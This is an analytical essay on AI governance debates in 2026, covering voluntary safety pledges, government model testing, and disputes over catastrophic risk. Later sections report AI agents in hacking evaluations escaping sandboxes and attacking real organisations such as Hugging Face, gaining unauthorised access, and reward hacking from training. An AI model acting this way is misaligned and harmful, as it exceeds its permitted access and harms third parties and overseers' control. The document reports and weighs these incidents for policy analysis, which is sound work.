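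Company money in elections is easier to interpret. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Google and Meta gave $10 million to launch a political committee that backs "pragmatic" candidates for the California legislature. People who expect large firms to resist binding rules would predict this. A company that fears its own technology and a company that wants to write the law would both fund Brad Carson's Public First Action, so Anthropic's backing of the group doesn't show which motive it has. We would have better evidence if the group opposed a federal bill that Anthropic supported.

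## Have voluntary pledges and government testers constrained companies?

The years since 2023 are a fair test of what companies do without a law to constrain them, because for most of that time hardly any law dealt specifically with frontier models. Kak told the Bletchley summit that a consensus among companies would stay fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national law.

A pledge constrains a company only if it makes the company act differently than it otherwise would have. A company that promises what it already does can keep its word without changing anything. A pledge may also hold for years and then fail when a rival, an investor or a government gives the company a reason to abandon it.

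### How well the companies kept their 2023 pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The last of them, Apple, joined in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight pledges to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

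On average, companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13.

| Pledge | Average score | Companies scoring zero, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI content | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
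| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 |

The paper's abstract gives a lower average score for the security of model weights, 17 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the paper's table of scores but appears in the text among the companies that scored zero.

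The companies scored highest on watermarking, but that score overstates their compliance because half of them make no audio or image models and earned the points without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Scores were much lower for testing before release, the centre of the 2023 announcement. Only seven companies documented any red-teaming by their own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk the pledge listed, from biological weapons to bias. All 16 published what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of abilities is also an advertisement. Five published safety evaluations.

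A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, and the company may still have kept its promise. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and describing in detail how they guard their model weights may help a thief. Other features of the method favour the companies. It relies on their own documents, so a false claim would earn a point. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned its child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

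The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, partly because the pledges are vague. Companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without defining success. Wang and colleagues doubted whether such general commitments mean much.

The study cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores from before July 2023. Its comparisons between companies suggest that the pledges mostly described what the leading developers already did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the rest. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's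 business better. Larger companies also have more staff to write the documents that earn points. Either explanation is consistent with Kak's 2023 suggestion that a government that asks companies for promises gets a list of things they are comfortable doing.

The pledges outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which placed legal duties on developers. Trump revoked the order soon after returning to office, while nobody formally withdrew the pledges. A binding rule can also be fragile if one person can revoke it, which is a reason to take Kak's reference to lawmakers literally.

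### Promises that a company can rewrite

At the Seoul summit of governments in May 2024, the successor to Bletchley, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already signed the White House pledges. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The eight commitments aimed at better risk management, more accountability and enough openness for outsiders to judge. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they were not binding. They did, however, reach developers in China and the Gulf faster than any American or European statute could have.

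According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks are at the core of the Seoul commitments. A company writes its own framework, describing which dangers it will look for in its models and how it will respond to them, and can change the framework later.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had contained a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

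Two of AI Now's leaders commented that week in interviews listed by the institute. Myers West told the radio programme Marketplace that the pledge had been the core of Anthropic's safety effort. If the company believed that its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, she said, "they would stop building them". Khlaaf told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Anthropic had always fallen short in its attempts to prevent human harm, despite its reputation. Myers West's comments suggest that removing the pledge was a real loss, while Khlaaf's suggest that much less was lost.

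Anthropic's change has a reasonable defence. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. But this reasoning is also an argument against relying on voluntary promises, because a pledge that lapses whenever competitors are close will lapse when companies have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure and want governments to bind every frontier developer at once. On this point, the evidence of 2026 supports Kak and the safety researchers equally.

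Companies have sometimes held models back without a law requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public and gave it only to selected organisations. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported that OpenAI announced in the last week of September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. At Bletchley, Kak had asked why a developer would make a product less profitable if nothing obliged it to.

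Khlaaf argued that restraint can be good publicity, and in The Guardian she called the Mythos announcement "a marketing post". Elsewhere she pointed out that Anthropic had given neither a false-alarm rate for the security flaws the model reported nor a comparison with existing tools. She also argued that the restricted release kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. That is partly right, but the British institute had access when the model launched in April.

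OpenAI's decision is harder to explain as advertising. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave the company legal and commercial reasons to be cautious, apart from conscience. So one answer to Kak's question is that scandal and the fear of lawsuits can partly substitute for regulation. But they take effect after something has gone wrong, and OpenAI remains free to decide next month that the same model is safe enough.

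### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm summary Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach.
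2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord's auditor and board committee go beyond the 2023 pledges, but its wording is weaker. The companies "believe each company should implement" its four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, carried by Homeland Security Newswire, is an analysis by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that examines foreign investment for security risks. His team wrote agreements that by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He wrote that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a belief.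 The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly and agree on standards.

Crowell & Moring warned that keeping that one firm promise to meet may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. AI Now has a related reason for unease, since rivals who meet to write their own industry's standards could use them to keep others out.

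Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that the accord does not define terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said it let companies define safety on their own terms and set no consequences for a breach. The Hungarian news site 444, in *Trump átnevezte a mesterséges intelligenciát, de továbbra sem szabályozza rendesen* (2026), observed that no public authority takes part in any of the four layers and that the companies did not promise to publish the results. The companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote that the accord leaves companies to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

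By 2026, groups like AI Now were no longer the only ones making this complaint. Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate worried about systems escaping control, wrote that "self-regulation isn't working". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of generative AI, read the accord as an agreement not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice, which is close to what Kak said about the July 2023 pledges.

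The dangers named in the first layer are all extreme. The four layers leave out bias and privacy, which the 2023 pledges covered. AI Now claims that closed talks between government and industry produce a short list of convenient subjects, and this claim fits the accord better than it fitted the original pledges.

It is less clear that the companies were responsible for how little the accord demands. Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had proposed regulating every US frontier developer, with outside audits and evaluators permanently based inside the companies, and Sam Altman had agreed to accept such evaluators. None of this made it into the accord. Trump had rejected calls for stricter rules, citing competition with China and economic growth. At least two of the six signatories had said publicly that they would accept more than the president asked of them, though they risked little by saying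 so while he was refusing.

### What access the testers got

The accord gave government testers no role, so their access still depends on separate voluntary arrangements. The British institute has made more of these arrangements than any other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and drawing skilled engineers into government for less than the private sector pays. Evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Just before the autumn's difficulties, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of the public release.

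In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for testing before its launch on 1 September. The institute's disclosure about the model confirms the main fact. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

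It is unclear whether Anthropic "declined" voluntarily. The company gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some officials in London suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back but had no confirmation, according to the Russian-language Minval Politika article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic would not comment, but a week earlier it had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

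The suspicion became more plausible within weeks. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported two days later that the White House's request to keep new models from British testers covered these releases and came from its Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not always prevented British testing, since the institute had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier.

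Access returned after 17 days. Narayan, the AI minister, credited talks with Washington and a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Kak's word "fragile" describes this episode well, but her remedy might not have prevented it. She expected trouble from companies that had no legal duty to cooperate. In September 2026 the pressure came from the White House, and a British statute could not have overridden its request to American firms. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would have covered Opus 5.5, if Anthropic wanted British customers, but not Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could buy.

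Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should do more work that does not depend on it. They suggest that it help British AI testing and certification companies win contracts, and that it study how to identify and trace AI agents. The government has calculated that the domestic testing and certification industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AI Now's worry about independence would apply here too, because an institute that judged frontier developers would also promote firms that hope to sell them services.

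Members of Parliament had begun to raise the same concern. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also called it a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, an organiser of the Bletchley summit, to take a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. This one appointment shows how closely the government's AI advisers are connected to the industry's, though it doesn't show that Anthropic influenced British policy.

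### What the testers changed

The American institute's record is harder to assess because there is less documentation. The State of Brand, an online publication, reported that the institute had done more than 40 model assessments by the spring of 2026, including of unreleased systems, and that all five major US laboratories were taking part voluntarily. I have no official confirmation of that number from the public record, so it should carry little weight.

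Trump hesitated before giving this work any formal standing. According to Lawfare, which covers national security law, a leaked draft of an executive order from May 2026 told federal agencies to protect their own computers against AI-assisted attacks and hire more cybersecurity staff, but for the most part did not regulate the industry. Trump postponed the order. In June he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release.

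That same month his administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a way to bypass their safeguards. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those working for American AI companies, and Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. These binding controls had a larger effect on a frontier release than any pledge or institute has had.

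Few people on either side of the dispute would want this as a model. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* called it a "kill switch" and argued that an executive able to send arbitrary enforcement letters would ignore any new federal law when it suited. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The controls restricted who could use the models by nationality and set no safety standard that Anthropic or anyone else could meet in advance. They show that companies respond quickly to legal force, but also that such force can be arbitrary without published tests or procedures.

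As far as outsiders can tell, the institutes have had much less effect on releases. Developers may well have fixed some of the dozens of vulnerabilities that the British institute found, which would be a real improvement. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri's list of its successes includes no model that a company delayed or withdrew as a result. If companies did change their plans after a private warning, neither they nor the institute has to announce it.

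The British institute has had a more visible influence on ministers. In late November it wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards.

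The institute's founders wanted this sort of knowledge inside government, and AI Now gives it too little credit. Burnham's request to the industry was still modest, and Sunak could have made it in much the same words in 2023. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" and "has asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible".

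### Pledges against statutes

Defenders of voluntary pledges can accept most of this record and still argue that pledges are useful, because they come faster than statutes, give enforcement agencies something to hold a company to, and can later become law.

Voluntary commitments did come faster than legislation. The White House had signatures from seven companies eight months after the launch of ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its powers over the developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Congress still has not passed an equivalent. But the 2023 commitments were a stopgap, meant to apply until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* warned that this might take a long time in the United States, and it has taken more than three years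 so far.

US consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken public promise, about privacy for instance, as deception. A company that promised to test its models and then did not could therefore face a case. AI Now has reason to like this argument because it doesn't depend on any new law on AI.

A deception claim requires a definite promise. It would be hard to prove in court that a company failed to "advance privacy", and harder still to prove a breach of the accord, which uses words like "believe" and "should". A company can also avoid deceiving anyone by changing its policy openly, as Anthropic did. The 2023 pledge to test models before release may be definite enough to support a claim.

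The consumer protection argument is plausible, but no enforcement case supports it yet. One may still come. Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reported on 30 September 2026 that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four officials leading Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep America ahead in AI. He would have to pursue companies whose success is part of his other job.

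The third argument, that pledges become law, has partly come true. California's SB 53 requires disclosures much like those companies promised at Seoul. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, while the accord's signatories say only that they believe they should have them, and California's SB 813 deals with how outside bodies should assess models. Crowell & Moring find many of the same principles in the FRONTIER Act before Congress. The pledges may have made these duties seem normal, letting legislators enact what companies had already called reasonable. But Crowell & Moring also credit the recent break-ins by AI agents with prompting state laws, and the states acted while the White House was trying to override them. In the accord, the companies said only that it "may make sense" over time to turn the four layers into law.

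In June 2026 AI executives asked the G7 governments to share oversight with them through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. This would meet Kak's objection to voluntary rules and part of her objection to closed meetings, though the companies would still have chosen the starting point.

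The EU already has a regime of the kind Kak asked for. Under the AI Act, as passed in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. It can call on the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute has none of these powers, and in September it would have needed the power to demand documents.

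Even these powers are limited, because a developer can keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of every country but one, and leave the Commission with little to examine. The powers are also only four months old, too new to tell whether the Commission will use them against a large American company while Washington objects. A statute doesn't end the fragility that worried Kak, either. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act while xAI was suing to stop it. Writing a promise into law gives the public a way to enforce it and makes any retreat public, but companies can keep fighting the law after it passes.

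## Are the extreme dangers substantiated?

People who agreed about lobbying, pledges and testers could still disagree about whether the extreme dangers are real. A warning of catastrophe usually contains three claims:

- AI models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.
- They sometimes act outside their instructions.
- More powerful systems that did so could cause human extinction.

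The claims that a model can take over a network, that it has done something nobody asked for, and that it might cause extinction each need their own evidence. Testers can measure the first and check logs for the second, but neither method gives the chance of extinction. Many people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three. Some critics make the opposite mistake and reject a well-supported claim because it appears beside a speculative one.

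### The Mythos dispute

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it claimed the model was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and writing exploits (code that uses those weaknesses to break in). Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair their software first.

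Khlaaf dismissed the announcement as marketing and told the BBC, in an interview listed by the AI Now Institute, that there were "a lot of cracks in this narrative". She wanted a false-positive rate, a comparison with existing security tools and independent checks. The missing false-positive rate matters because engineers may lose more time than they save if a tool reports 1,000 flaws and only ten are real. A comparison is also needed, since the new model has added little if an older scanner finds the same ten.

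The British AI Security Institute describes two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test used a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, where an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

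Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

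The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

For the skills they covered, the tests answer Khlaaf's complaint that nobody independent could examine the model, but they do not answer her other two objections. The institute compared Mythos Preview with earlier AI models but not with conventional security tools. Its tests also could not produce a false-positive rate, because a model either reaches its target or doesn't. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute said it therefore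 could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) fills some of the gaps by reviewing the public evidence up to June. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. The result supports Anthropic's claim about exploits.

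The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had also just received a great deal of free computing, and Epoch notes that earlier models might have found as many flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic displayed, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one.

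Khlaaf's strongest support comes from curl, widely used software whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard case because it is among the most heavily audited software in the world. Its maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare also said that the model raised few false alarms. These reports from individual users don't replace the overall rate that Khlaaf asked for.

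More than 100 security experts and executives took a similar view in June, when they asked the US government to lift its export controls on the Mythos models. They wrote that the models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Some of them may have wanted the models for their own work, which would give them a reason to play down the danger. Their argument also makes Mythos itself less alarming but AI models in general more so. If several models have nearly the same skills, Anthropic's restraint with Mythos protected the public less than its announcement implied.

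A remark by Senator Mark Warner makes Khlaaf's demand for details look even wiser. Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the general who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner was describing a government test of its own systems, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* explains, though social media users took him to mean that AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, said it would be a mistake to read the remark literally and regretted leaving out caveats. But a US official confirmed to the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Without details of the test, outsiders can't tell how much help the model had or what "broke into" meant.

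Public evidence supports the claim that models have dangerous abilities, at least against small, weakly defended networks. Khlaaf may still be right that Anthropic wanted publicity, since a company can advertise a real ability. Her criticism is strongest when aimed at the claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous and at the missing figures, which Anthropic could have published without helping attackers.

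### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. In July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's test of their hacking skills left their sandbox to pursue a goal in the test and attacked Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *TechTonic*, Hugging Face called it the first attack it had seen an AI agent carry out from start to finish on its own. Anthropic later found three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, reportedly without those organisations noticing. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during testing, according to Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* (2026).

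The British institute had the same problem in its own tests. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute was running without its usual safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In the most serious case, the maintainer of an open-source project noticed what an agent was attempting and blocked it.

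Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, which is high for behaviour that nobody requested. But the figure comes from a single hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in an office or a hospital. The totals also don't give a rate for each model, since Mythos 5 may have had more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's own search makes such cases look much rarer. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four. Anthropic counted faulty evaluations, while the institute counted runs, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless. The two results are consistent if agents rarely cause trouble in ordinary use but do so much more often when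 testers set them a hacking task and leave a way out.

People who fear loss of control regard the incidents as early signs of it. The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, because it served their immediate goal. Bengio and colleagues had predicted this sort of fault in systems that learn from rewards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their training for the incidents. Both companies use reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat on a test or do harm if that raises its reward. The newsletter Big Technology, whose writer is sceptical of extinction forecasts, called the attack "a glimpse" of what people fear, because hundreds of agents had coordinated it.

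AI Now attributes the incidents to the companies' neglect. Khlaaf told Bloomberg, in a comment listed by AI Now, that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" long before it reached Hugging Face's data. Myers West told The Guardian that executives were warning about their technology while cutting investment in basic security. In October Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist at AI Now, told The New York Times that AI companies are responsible for the failure to apply standard security, according to AI Now's summary. In its 2026 research, AI Now treats AI agents as a security hazard, even when companies use them for defence.

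The facts support much of this. Anthropic blamed human error involving its evaluation partner, and Meta blamed a faulty configuration. The British institute's incidents are harder for AI Now to blame on commercial haste, since a government body with no product to sell ran the tests. Myers West's claim about spending could be checked against company budgets, but the published summary of her comment includes no figures.

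Weak security explains how the agents got out, and training may explain why they then attacked someone. AI Now is right about who should be liable, and right that calling an agent "rogue" can shift attention from the company to the software. But even when a company is at fault for weak security, people outside it will also want to know whether its agents are prone to attack. Help Net Security points out that a human security tester must have written permission defining which systems he may attack, and argues that companies should hold their agents to similar limits.

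AI Now's explanation is reassuring only if ordinary security can keep stopping the agents, which depends on the abilities that the British institute measured. Defences that would have stopped an agent in July 2026 may not stop one two years later. But defenders can use the same models, and the institute has not yet shown that any model can defeat a well-defended network. People could also lose control of a powerful system through neglect, so a company's failure to take known precautions should worry both camps.

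In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, a computer security professor at Harvard, said that sandbox escapes had not surprised security researchers. His group had published work on preventing them a year earlier, when some people told him he was guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality". He found the companies' explanations plausible and commended them for publishing, but said the public could not fully verify the timeline or know what the companies had left out. This uncertainty applies to both readings, because the detailed logs would show whether the agents had to defeat serious protections or simply found an opening.

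### Extinction estimates

The agents' attacks were break-ins, far short of human extinction. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to become far more capable, pursue aims that people did not want, defeat everyone who tried to stop them, and acquire the means to kill people everywhere. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns the first two conditions, showing that abilities are growing fast and that today's agents sometimes do things nobody wanted.

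Prospect reports Hubinger's estimate, which is one of several. The other figures below come from New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*.

| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | the same, without strong regulation | 30 years |
| AI experts surveyed in 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or permanent loss of power | 100 years |
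| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | AI goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | not stated |

The figures are similar but refer to different events over different periods. If the chance were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean at least a 27 per cent chance over 30 years, well above Hinton's 10 per cent. Yet Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". He may have become more worried, or he may not treat either number as precise. By contrast, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the chance is smaller than that of an asteroid strike.

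Engineers estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened by listing the steps that would lead to one and multiplying the chances, using records of how often pumps or valves fail. Nobody has such records for the steps that lead to extinction, and small disagreements about each step grow when multiplied. If each of the four conditions above has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the combined chance is 0.16 per cent, about 40 times lower. Sensible people could reach either answer, and the evidence from 2026 would not show which was right.

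Big Technology calls such forecasts "guesswork" and says that a percentage only makes them look mathematical. That is a fair description of the numbers' origin, but the newsletter also accepts that many people in Silicon Valley believe what they say. Hubinger's estimate is good evidence of what a well-placed researcher thinks. Similarly, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus thought Coxon could testify to common opinion inside the companies, but that some of his claims were speculative or outside his expertise.

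Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who used to work with Google and co-founded Adaption, denies that extinction is "a credible risk". In an interview with NDTV, she asked why the debate centred on one future event rather than on evidence. She recalled that Altman had considered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, and said that it now seems like "a quaint memory". Hooker worries more about misinformation, agents with access to people's bank accounts, and a few large companies deciding who has to slow down.

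The GPT-2 example shows that developers can raise false alarms, which is a reason to discount their word. But it is weak evidence against later warnings that outsiders have tested. The British institute confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos, and sceptics who thought sandbox escapes were science fiction were also wrong. Neither side's record so far is much evidence about extinction, because no one could yet have been proved right or wrong about it.

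Khlaaf's criticism is more fundamental. She told CNN that "scientific claims require falsifiability", meaning that it must be possible to prove them wrong, or they become like religious arguments. In WIRED in November 2026, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the established methods of risk assessment. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports her complaint that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her main example of a concrete danger was the use of AI models to operate nuclear systems, which she thinks could cause catastrophic failures.

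Hubinger's estimate is hard to falsify, which is a serious problem. Nobody would be left to record an extinction, and survival is only weak evidence against the estimate. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of extinction over ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. After ten years without extinction, that person should still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of having been right.

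But people can test the steps behind the estimate. If AI systems never pursued goals their developers had not intended, or if developers could always stop them, the argument for extinction would fail. Experiments and incidents provide evidence on both questions. According to AI Now's summary, Milanov wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI doomerism "isn't based on any scientific work". If so, he went too far, because there is scientific work on reward hacking, sandbox escapes and what models can do to a network. The inference from these findings to human extinction is the weak part of the argument.

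Khlaaf's nuclear example also concerns an accident that has not happened. Its risk is easier to assess because engineers know how reactors fail and can measure how often a model gives a wrong answer. That makes it a better subject for regulation today, though a risk that is hard to estimate can still be large. But anyone who calls a risk impossible to estimate can't use a figure of 10 per cent to decide which laws should come first.

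MIT Technology Review's writers made a similar distinction, according to Business Today. They saw credible ways for AI to contribute to deaths through cyberattacks, weapons and disease, but considered it highly uncertain whether such harms could lead to extinction. One contributor saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with its present abilities. Another was more cautious, because some developments once dismissed as speculative had become more plausible.

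Bengio also contributed to the WIRED article, and some of his remarks resemble AI Now's arguments. He described the rivalry between the United States and China and the competition between companies as a struggle for dominance, and wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly so that society could prepare. He and Khlaaf disagree about whether extinction belongs in a serious assessment of risk, but both see danger in companies racing to deploy systems that nobody fully controls.

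### Evidence that would change minds

AI Now would have reason to take loss of control more seriously if agents kept trying to exceed their instructions in environments that independent engineers had secured properly. Counting attempts would be more useful than counting escapes, because good security can prevent escapes without preventing the attempts, which are what people disagree about. Evidence that agents deliberately conceal their actions from monitors or resist being switched off would be stronger, provided outsiders could repeat the experiments. Successful attacks on networks with alert defenders would also be stronger evidence. The British institute plans to build such tests, with active monitoring and a response to each attack.

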